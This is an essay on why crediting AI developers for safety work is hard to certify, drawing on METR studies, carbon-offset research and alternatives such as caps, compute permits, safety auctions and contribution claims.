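Companies can run controlled tests on people as well as on models. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) describe a randomised trial with 96 of Google's own software engineers. They estimated that the AI tools of summer 2024 cut the time for a complex task by about 21%, with a large margin of error. A company could test a new safety procedure similarly, by using it on some projects and not others.

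None of these tests covers the behavioural counterfactual, which is what the developer would have done without the credit. The developer might have added the filter anyway because it was afraid of lawsuits. A certifier would need both parts:

expected additional gain = effect of the safeguard × chance that the developer would have left it out

If that chance was 10%, the credit accounts for an expected 28 of the 280 harmful answers the filter prevented. The certifier can measure the 280 very accurately and still not know whether to multiply it by 10% or 90%.

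The technical test doesn't entirely avoid this problem, because someone has to decide what to compare the safeguard with. The developer might otherwise have used a cheaper filter that let 60 harmful answers through, in which case the better filter prevented only 40 more. A developer selling credits would like the certifier to switch off all the safeguards before measuring, and the certifier can't tell whether that is the right comparison without knowing what the developer would have done.

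A government could try to test developers' decisions with a lottery. Developers might submit 40 safety projects, and the government could give credits to 20 of them at random. If 12 of the other 20 go ahead anyway, about 60% of the credited projects probably would have gone ahead without credits. This would be much better evidence than an interview with the developer, and it would measure the share of additional projects without anyone judging each one.

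The developers would know which projects had lost the lottery and could shelve a few to make the credit look more necessary. With only four or five companies taking part, each would realise that its choices could affect the size of next year's credits. Even an honest company could distort the result by moving the money it saved on credited projects to the others. A lottery would work better with hundreds of small research groups than with the largest AI companies.

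### When people misjudge their own counterfactual

Even an honest developer might be wrong about what it would have done. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial in which METR asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on software projects they knew well. After the programmers defined each task, the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI for it. The programmers forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

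This result is outdated as a measure of AI's usefulness, because the tools are from early 2025 and have improved greatly since. It is still good evidence that people can be badly wrong about how their own work would go under other conditions. The programmers knew the projects and themselves, and had no financial stake in the forecast, yet they got the direction of the effect wrong.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the original programmers now seemed to be 18% faster with AI, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new ones seemed to be 4% faster, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower.

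METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More programmers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged some. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The study was therefore missing the people and tasks that AI would have helped most. Self-selection made AI look less useful here, whereas in Victoria it made offsets look more useful. In both cases the researchers could measure the outcome well but had trouble finding a sound comparison for it.

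Asking people is cheaper than running a trial, but METR (2026), in a survey published in May, warns that respondents have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a survey of staff. METR (2026), also in May, judged that this survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions, among other problems.

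The programmers were predicting how long a task would take, while a company claiming a credit has to say whether it would have paid for a project. A company probably knows its own spending decisions better than a programmer knows the effect of a new tool, but companies also mispredict what they will spend. For example, OpenAI may have intended to give its safety team the computing power it promised.

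So developers are a less reliable source on what they would have done without credits than the argument assumes, but the certifier still has no better one. Honest mistakes may not cancel out either, because a safety team that wrongly believes its managers would refuse to fund a project will apply for a credit, while a team that wrongly believes they would fund it may not.

### What METR could estimate inside Anthropic

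When a company gives outsiders internal access, they can judge much better what it would have done. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic is improving its models than it used to, and how much of the increase is due to AI helping with the research. The assessment is not about credits, but it requires the same kind of inference about what would otherwise have happened inside a company.

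METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks and about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team studied internal test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic gave METR free use of its AI but did not pay METR for the work. The team saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models.

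METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR used the trend from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline for later scores. Using this baseline is much like assuming that a forest will keep disappearing at its past rate. After October 2025, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

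That interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR made other reasonable choices in the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, and that a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could have made the later increase look too large. Considering other evidence as well, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

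METR then had to estimate how fast Anthropic would be improving its models without AI's help. It was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the increase, and it tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the rate has doubled, that guess implies that Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

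Access to unreleased models changed the answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at the old speed. The unreleased models make that hard to believe, and including recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders without access have to rely on what the company publishes. Kwa used the figure on merged code and concluded that AI had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, but others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

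METR also disagreed with Anthropic on a question whose answer mattered to the company. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI could speed up AI research too much, for which Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it more likely too high than too low, but said a true figure above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

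In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in mid-July, but thinks they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. This doesn't mean Anthropic was dishonest. The figure of 1.97 is below the threshold of 2, and one result just below a threshold isn't suspicious in the way that hundreds of pollution readings just below a legal limit are. But the public version left out doubts that Anthropic had recorded privately, and readers found out only because METR had seen both.

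Readers can't check METR's work very well either. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could say where its conclusions depended on missing evidence, but not what the evidence was. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

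The reason Anthropic gave is plausible and would apply to safety credits too. The best evidence of what a developer would have done is often its plans for future models, which it has good reason to hide from rivals. When a company has less to protect, it can give an outsider access and publish everything. For example, Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) but did neither, though the reviewers had worked only from the company's internal report.

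A certifier could work with confidential evidence, as tax inspectors do. METR saw the redacted material, so the redactions affected its readers but not its own judgement. This seriously weakens the claim that a certifier has to take the developer's word. If the law gave certifiers the same access, they could reach their own conclusions, though the public would have to trust the certifiers.

But METR's access was limited, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a certifier of safety credits would need this information.

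METR also had an easier question to answer than a credit certifier would. It was estimating how quickly research was going and had a series of test scores to extend, whereas a certifier would have to estimate what executives would have decided under a different tax law. Even so, METR's estimates of the increase above the old trend ranged from 0.1 to 1.9 times the old rate, depending on the analysis. If a credit had paid Anthropic for that increase, the largest payment would have been 19 times the smallest. Anthropic would have had a strong reason to argue for a favorable analysis and to choose what it showed METR accordingly.

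### Ten safety projects

A small model shows how much a certifier's ignorance could cost. Suppose AI developers are considering ten safety projects that cost 8 each. Six are worth 9 each to the developers, perhaps because customers want more reliable products, so the developers would do these anyway for a profit of 1 each. The other four are worth only 1 each, so nobody would do them without a credit.

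A credit of 10 makes all ten projects worth doing. The four that were unprofitable now bring in 1 + 10 = 11 and cost 8. The government pays 100 and gets four projects that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so 40% of the claims are additional and each additional project costs it 25.

If the government cut the credit to 5, the four unprofitable projects would bring in only 6 each, so the companies would drop them. The other six would still go ahead and claim the credit, so the government would pay 30 and get nothing for it. In this example, any credit below 7 is wasted, and any credit above 7 makes 40% of claims additional. No single credit amount attracts the four projects without the six, because a company that was going to do a project anyway will accept any payment.

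The government could hire a reviewer to assess each project before it starts. If the reviewer judges 80% of additional projects and 80% of the others correctly, it will on average approve 3.2 of the four additional projects and 1.2 of the six others. The share of approved projects that are additional rises to 3.2 ÷ 4.4, or about 73%.

This requires the reviewer to tell the two kinds apart. Companies with planned projects will learn what a successful application looks like and submit the same spreadsheets showing that the project would lose money. If their projects also pass 80% of the time, the reviewer approves 4.8 of them along with the 3.2 additional ones, so the additional share is 3.2 ÷ 8, or 40% again.

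| Scheme | Projects credited | Additional projects | Additional share | Total paid | Paid per additional project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit of 10, no reviewer | 10 | 4 | 40% | 100 | 25 |
| Credit of 5, no reviewer | 6 | 0 | 0% | 30 | No additional projects |
| Credit of 10, reviewer right 80% of the time | 4.4 | 3.2 | 73% | 44 | 13.75 |
| Credit of 10, both kinds pass 80% of the time | 8 | 3.2 | 40% | 80 | 25 |

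In the last case the government is worse off than if it had no reviewer. It pays as much for each additional project, gets fewer of them and also pays the reviewer. The reviewer might not notice, because it still approves 80% of the projects that deserve a credit. Whether the review helps depends on how many of the other projects it rejects, which nobody can calculate without knowing which projects were going to happen anyway.

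Whether 40% is good enough depends on what the credit is used for. If each extra safety project is worth 30 to the public, paying 25 for it is reasonable, even though most of the money is wasted. But if each credit allowed a company to create as much risk as one project removes, the deal would be very bad. Without a reviewer, the public would accept ten units of risk in return for four units of real safety. With the good reviewer, it would still lose, accepting 4.4 units of risk in return for 3.2 units of safety.

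Real projects wouldn't fall into two neat groups, so a smaller credit would usually attract some additional work, though less than a larger one.

### Why a good average prediction isn't enough

Economists have studied the same problem in carbon markets. Adam Millard-Ball's *The Trouble with Voluntary Emissions Trading* (2013) and Arthur van Benthem and Suzi Kerr's *Scale and Transfers in International Emissions Offset Programs* (2013) deal with schemes in which a regulator has to predict what each participant would emit without credits. The participants know more about this than the regulator and can choose whether to join.

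As with the 100 farms whose owners could choose whether to enrol, a baseline can be right on average but wrong for the participants who join. Suppose five AI developers would spend 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140 on safety without a credit. The certifier can't tell them apart, so it gives each the average, 100, as its baseline. The developers that would have spent 120 and 140 anyway join and collect credits for 20 and 40 without changing anything. Those that would have spent 60 and 80 would have to add 40 and 20 before they earned any credits, so they probably stay out. The scheme issues 60 units of credit for no extra safety spending.

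The errors would cancel out if developers below the baseline had to pay a penalty, but then they wouldn't volunteer. The certifier could instead raise the baseline to 130, which would cut the false credits from 60 to 10. But a developer that was going to spend 120 would then have to spend 10 more before it earned any credits, and might not bother. Paying less for each unit can also discourage developers from spending more, as the credit of 5 did.

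Van Benthem and Kerr find that crediting works better on a larger scale, such as a whole region's forests instead of individual plots. A landowner can then no longer enrol only the plots that were never in danger, and errors about individual plots partly cancel out. An AI scheme could likewise credit a company's whole safety programme. If one company owned all ten projects in the earlier example, and the certifier knew the company would do six of them anyway, the scheme could pay only for the seventh onwards. At a credit of 10 per project, this would cost 40 instead of 100, and every credited project would be additional.

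But the certifier would have to know that the number was six. With thousands of forest plots, a regulator can predict the total fairly well without knowing much about any one plot. The safety budgets of five AI companies depend on a few executives and on an industry that can boom or crash for all five at once, so the certifier's errors would often be in the same direction.

These errors matter more the larger they are relative to the change a credit can produce. Suppose a credit would lead each developer to spend 10 more on safety, but the certifier sets baselines 30 too low for half of the developers and 30 too high for the rest. Developers whose baselines are too low would each claim credit for 40, of which only 10 was additional. The others would have to spend 30 more before earning anything, so they would stay out. Three-quarters of the credits issued would therefore come from the certifier's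 errors.

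## Ways to reward AI safety that do not rest on a developer's counterfactual

A credit pays for improvement, so a certifier has to estimate what a developer would have done without the credit. A government could instead charge developers for the danger they create, limit the total danger, or decide which products they may release. It would then only need to know what developers actually do. A company that wanted recognition for funding safety work could report what it spent without claiming any particular result. Most AI versions of these schemes are only proposals, but carbon markets and other regulation provide some evidence on how they might work.

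### Credits and allowances

Under a cap on carbon emissions, a government decides how much pollution it will accept and gives away or sells that many allowances. Each factory must hand in one allowance for every tonne it has emitted. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) points out that nobody can create new allowances, whereas the supply of credits has no limit because anyone who emits less than a baseline can earn them.

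Suppose two factories under a cap have 100 one-tonne allowances between them. If the first cuts its emissions by 10 tonnes, it can sell 10 allowances to the second, and the total stays at 100 tonnes even if the first would have made the cut anyway. But if the second instead buys credits from a factory outside the cap for a cut that factory had already planned, total emissions rise, as with any non-additional offset.

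A government still needs a rough forecast to set a useful cap. From 2005 to 2007 the European Union issued more allowances than companies needed, and their price fell to zero. But a cap that is too high has no effect, so it does less harm than a false credit, which increases pollution.

A cap can also fail if companies can use credits to meet it. Broekhoff, Conley and Patnaik (2026), in *Project-Based Carbon Credit Markets*, report that between 2008 and 2012 European companies used credits for 1.058 billion tonnes, most of them non-additional, to meet their obligations. By the end of 2012 a credit cost less than 0.50 euros and an allowance about 5 euros, so a company could profit by handing in credits and selling its allowances. Even if companies can use credits for only 8% of what they owe, credits could replace about 80% of the intended cut when the cap is 10% below normal emissions. A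 cap on AI risk would have the same weakness if developers could meet it with safety credits.

Free allowances create a smaller problem. If a government hands them out according to past use, companies have a reason to use more before the scheme starts. Companies would again be setting their own reference point, but if the total number of allowances is fixed, this only affects which companies get the money. Bornstein and Bedi's own plan for AI would give each company allowances in proportion to its output, so the total could grow with the industry. The plan covers the energy that companies use to run their models, and it aims to save energy and help smaller companies compete, not to make AI safer.

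### Permits for computing power

Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a cap that does take safety into account. A regulator would limit the computing power available for high-stakes training runs and auction permits, which developers could then trade. Independent evaluations would affect how many permits each developer needed:

permits needed = computing power × risk multiplier

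Suppose a training run uses 100 units of computing power. With a multiplier of 1, the developer needs 100 permits. If evaluators find strong safeguards and reduce the multiplier to 0.8, the developer needs 80, which saves $10 million if permits cost $500,000 each. A developer with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5 would need 150.

The regulator would have to observe a developer's computing power and safeguards, but not its reasons for having them. A developer that was always going to be careful would need fewer permits because its model is less dangerous. The scheme would also be compulsory, so developers couldn't join only when they had something to gain, as landholders can with offsets.

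Computing power is relatively easy to measure, since data centres already log it and bill for it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that outsiders can verify it and that regulators can assess it before training begins. More capable models also tend to use more of it. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls computing power "a very imperfect proxy" for risk and advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it. The European Union's AI Act uses it for the less demanding purpose of deciding which models need closer evaluation, with a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations.

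The link between computing power and danger also changes over time. *Certified Safe* (2024) says that "today's frontier models are tomorrow's lightweights". Bornstein and Bedi argue that American limits on chip exports pushed the Chinese company DeepSeek to find more efficient methods, and that DeepSeek matched leading models at a fraction of the cost. A cap on computing power might similarly lead developers to get more dangerous abilities out of each unit of computing power.

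The risk multiplier is supposed to account for differences like these, but setting it brings judgement back into the scheme. Suppose the regulator issues 1,000 permits and every developer starts with a multiplier of 1. If evaluators later cut all the multipliers to 0.5, the same permits cover 2,000 units of computing power. Total risk stays the same if the models are half as dangerous per unit, but it rises if the evaluators were too generous, even though nobody has exceeded the cap. The regulator could prevent this by limiting raw computing power as well, although developers would then gain less from being safe.

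Another difficulty is that evaluators can't test a model's safeguards before the model exists. The regulator could collect permits after training, as carbon schemes collect allowances at the end of the year, but by then the developer would already have a dangerous model. Christoph also expects some developers to split up their training runs to stay below the threshold. He compares the scheme to banking rules, which require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets and so give them a reason to make their assets look safe.

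### Fees based on experts' estimates

A government could also charge for risk without setting a cap. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) suggests compulsory government insurance for AI disasters too large for private insurers. Developers of models above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk. In the American scheme for nuclear power, operators paid according to a plant's maximum output, so they couldn't reduce the fee by running the plant more carefully. A fee based only on computing power would have the same fault.

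The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They earn the most for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

Suppose experts are asked whether a certain kind of model has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster. On average, they predict that 20% of them will say yes, but 35% do. Because "yes" is more common than predicted, it earns a bonus, and "no" doesn't. An expert who thinks the chance is above 1% will take her own opinion as a sign that others may share it, and will expect most people to underestimate how many do. She should therefore expect an honest answer to pay best, as long as she thinks most of the others are honest too.

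A developer would still want to report a low risk to reduce its fee. Trout suggests making the survey payments much larger, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Most of the respondents would be independent experts, and the government would fine developers for colluding. But if a developer's answers affected only its rivals' fees, it might exaggerate the risk instead.

The scheme relies on what developers know about danger, not on what they would have done without a reward, and their answers can be checked against those of people with nothing to gain. Developers can also reveal how risky they think a model is without publishing the secrets behind that opinion. But honest experts can be wrong, and there may never be enough AI disasters to show whether their estimates were accurate. Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing. A rich developer could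 also pay the fee and go ahead, and no government could pay compensation after a disaster that killed everyone.

Trout would use some of the money to top up what developers give to safety research, with much larger top-ups for projects that several of them support. Under the usual formula, a project that gets $4 million from one developer receives no top-up, while one that gets $1 million from each of four developers receives another $12 million. The formula therefore favours research that is useful to the whole industry. Developers could still collect public money for projects they were going to fund anyway, but the money wouldn't give them permission to do anything dangerous.

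### Minimum standards and auctions

The simplest alternative is a minimum standard that every developer must meet and that earns no credit. The regulator only needs to observe whether a model passes. Because the regulator pays no one, it doesn't waste money on developers that would have passed anyway. The tests must be reliable, and the reforms that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest would probably help.

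A minimum standard gives companies no reason to exceed it. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proves this in a simple model where safety costs money and every AI model that passes gets the same permission. Each company spends exactly enough to pass, or stays out of the market if passing costs more than the product is worth.

Tradable credits can reward companies for beating a standard. In the 1980s, American refiners that put less lead in their petrol than the standard allowed could sell credits to refiners that put in more. Some sellers might have made cleaner petrol anyway, but the credits were measured against a common standard, so petrol still had to meet that standard on average. Broekhoff and colleagues report that lead levels fell faster than projected, at a cost about 20% lower than that of alternatives without trading. However,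 AI safety has no unit that is as easy to measure as the lead in a litre of petrol.

Bornstein and colleagues propose an auction to reward developers that exceed the minimum safety standard. Developers spend what they like on safety and submit their models. The regulator scores each model's safety and rejects any that fall below the minimum. It then pairs up the rest at random and gives a prize, such as a tax credit, to the developer of the safer model in each pair. Developers can't recover what they spent, whether they win or lose.

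In their model, every participating company spends more than the minimum. Suppose the companies value the prize at different amounts, spread evenly between zero and $10 million. The formula for the best strategy then simplifies to:

extra safety spending = (value of the prize to the company)² ÷ $20 million

A company that values the prize at $6 million would spend an extra $1.8 million, and one that values it at $10 million would spend an extra $5 million. In simulations, the auction raised safety levels by about 20% and participation by up to 15% compared with a minimum standard alone.

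These results depend on the assumptions that the regulator can measure safety with a single score and that a higher score always costs more. The second assumption fails for any benchmark on which scores rise as models become more capable, because a developer could win by building a more capable model. The auction might also work badly with only four or five developers, who could guess each other's plans or agree not to compete. A developer that was always going to have the safest model could win the prize without changing anything. That would waste the prize money, but every model on the market would still have passed the minimum standard.

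### Approval before release

A regulator could also decide case by case whether a developer may release a product. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) uses an economic model to compare this approach with taxes when developers expect less harm from their products than the public does.

Suppose a product would bring in $100 million. The regulator thinks there is a 15% chance that it will cause $1 billion of damage, an expected cost of $150 million. The developer thinks the chance is 5%, an expected cost of $50 million. If the government taxes only the damage that occurs, the developer expects a profit and releases the product, although the regulator expects the public to lose.

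An upfront tax of $150 million would stop the release. But it might be better to try the product on a small group first, and that makes the tax harder to set. A confident developer will want a larger trial than a worried one, so the same tax rate can't produce the right trial size for both. The government could adjust the rate to each developer's beliefs, but confident developers would then pay a higher rate, so they would pretend to be worried.

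Guerreiro and colleagues find that a regulator can solve this by limiting the size of the trial and then using the results to approve or withdraw the product. Developers in the model are never more worried than the regulator, so they all want a trial at least as large as the limit allows. The regulator can therefore get the right trial without finding out what any of them believes. More than 50 financial regulators use such limited trials for new products, and governments have used them for driverless cars.

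Approval doesn't require a baseline or a credit, because permission to sell is the reward. The regulator still has to observe the trial's results and judge the remaining risk. The model assumes that the regulator judges well and that withdrawing a product ends the harm. A developer can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded. A small trial may also miss a rare disaster. An overly cautious regulator will keep useful products off the market.

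### Contributions that cancel nothing

A company can fund safety work without claiming that the work offsets anything. In carbon markets this is called a contribution claim. A company that buys credits for 1,000 tonnes traditionally says it has cancelled 1,000 tonnes of its own emissions. With a contribution claim, it instead says how much it spent and on what.

Some companies have already changed their wording. After a Dutch court found the airline KLM's earlier claims misleading, KLM told customers that "compensation through nature development is not possible", according to Carbon Market Watch's *FAQ* (2026). The bank ING stopped buying carbon credits in 2022 and said it would not use the projects it supports to claim carbon neutrality. The wording matters because almost two-thirds of people in one European survey thought "carbon neutral" products caused no emissions. From September 2026,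 the European Union will ban claims that offsets make a product carbon neutral.

A company can set its contribution as a share of its revenue or profits. This approach would suit AI because it doesn't require a unit for measuring safety. A developer with $10 billion in revenue might give 0.5%, or $50 million, to independent researchers. An auditor could check that it paid the money and that the researchers did the work. People who donate to make up for their chatbot subscriptions could also call their donations contributions, so they wouldn't have to calculate how much harm they were cancelling.

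With a contribution claim, a developer can't use a false gain to justify real harm, but the gain may still be false. The developer might have given the money anyway, or the project might achieve nothing. EIA UK's *EIA Position on Carbon Credits and Offsetting* (2026) warns that the problems with carbon credits remain however a buyer uses them. A developer that said its money had "prevented 500 cyberattacks" would need a counterfactual to support that claim.

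Contributions may also attract less money. Broekhoff and colleagues report that carbon markets have been reluctant to adopt them because buyers think they are worth less than offset claims. This is a real loss if the projects are good, but offset claims were valuable partly because customers believed something untrue.

### One filter under three schemes

In the earlier example, a weapons filter cuts a chatbot's harmful answers from 300 to 20 per 1,000 dangerous requests. Suppose the developer spent $4 million on the filter and lets other companies use it for free.

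| | Credit | Permit | Contribution claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone has to check | The test results, and whether the developer would have built the filter anyway | The computing power and the test results | The $4 million and the work it paid for |
| What the developer can say | "The credit led us to prevent 280 harmful answers" | "Our safeguards earned a lower risk multiplier" | "We spent $4 million on a filter that anyone can use" |
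| What it can do as a result | Sell the credit or, if the rules allow, use it to justify a risk elsewhere | Train the model with fewer permits | Nothing it couldn't do before |

Suppose the credit lets the developer release a second chatbot without the filter, which a regulator would otherwise have required. If each chatbot gets 1,000 dangerous requests, the filtered one gives 20 harmful answers and the unfiltered one gives 300, for a total of 320. If the developer would not have filtered its first chatbot without the credit, the total would have been 320 anyway, so the trade does no harm. But if it would have filtered the first chatbot anyway, the total without the credit would have been only 40. In that case, the credit multiplies the number of harmful answers by eight, even though every test result was correct.

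Under the permit scheme, the filter might reduce the multiplier from 1 to 0.8, so a run of 100 units needs 80 permits. The developer saves 20 permits even if it always intended to build the filter, but the number of permits in circulation doesn't change. The evaluators could still set the wrong multiplier. If it should have been 0.9, the developer should have needed 90 permits, and the 10 extra permits it saved now cover risk that the cap was supposed to prevent. More testing could reveal that mistake, but not what the developer had intended.

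### Whether an imperfect price is better than none

Christoph argues that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all". Europe's carbon market started badly, but the EU tightened the cap, and emissions covered by the scheme have since fallen by about 47%. Other policies and cheaper renewable energy probably contributed, but abandoning the market when the price first crashed would still have been a mistake. Broekhoff and colleagues make a similar case for carbon credits, pointing out that projects to protect forests and distribute cleaner stoves have reduced emissions and helped local people, despite receiving too many credits.

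The best reply comes from *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025), which compares Indian wind farms that received credits with smaller, less windy farms built farther from the electricity grid without credits, in the same state and year. If the worse farm was worth building without credits, the better one almost certainly was too. In 2011, for example, a 91.8-megawatt farm in Gujarat received credits, while a company built a 7.5-megawatt farm ten miles away without them, at a less windy site farther from the grid.

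Calel and colleagues identified 257 such farms among the 476 that received credits, and these received 52% of the credits. A lottery would have wasted fewer credits. If polluters used all the wasted credits to emit more, they added 28 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere. To make up for this, the other farms would have had to save 2.12 tonnes per credit instead of one. Calel and colleagues conclude that a wasted offset is worse than an ordinary wasted subsidy because it also allows extra pollution.

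Christoph is mostly right about prices on harm, since a permit that costs half as much as it should will still discourage some dangerous training runs. Calel and colleagues are right about credits that permit harm. The effect of a stove project that receives too many credits depends on who pays for it. If a donor does, emissions fall by whatever the stoves really save. If a power company uses all the credits to emit more, total emissions rise, just as a habitat offset that falls short causes a net loss of habitat. Discounting the credits would help, but only if the regulator knew roughly how large a discount to apply.

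A price on harm can also do damage if it replaces stricter regulation. Suppose a regulator would have blocked a very dangerous training run, but a new permit scheme lets any developer proceed if it buys permits. A low price could then be worse than no price, because the developer would pay it and start training.
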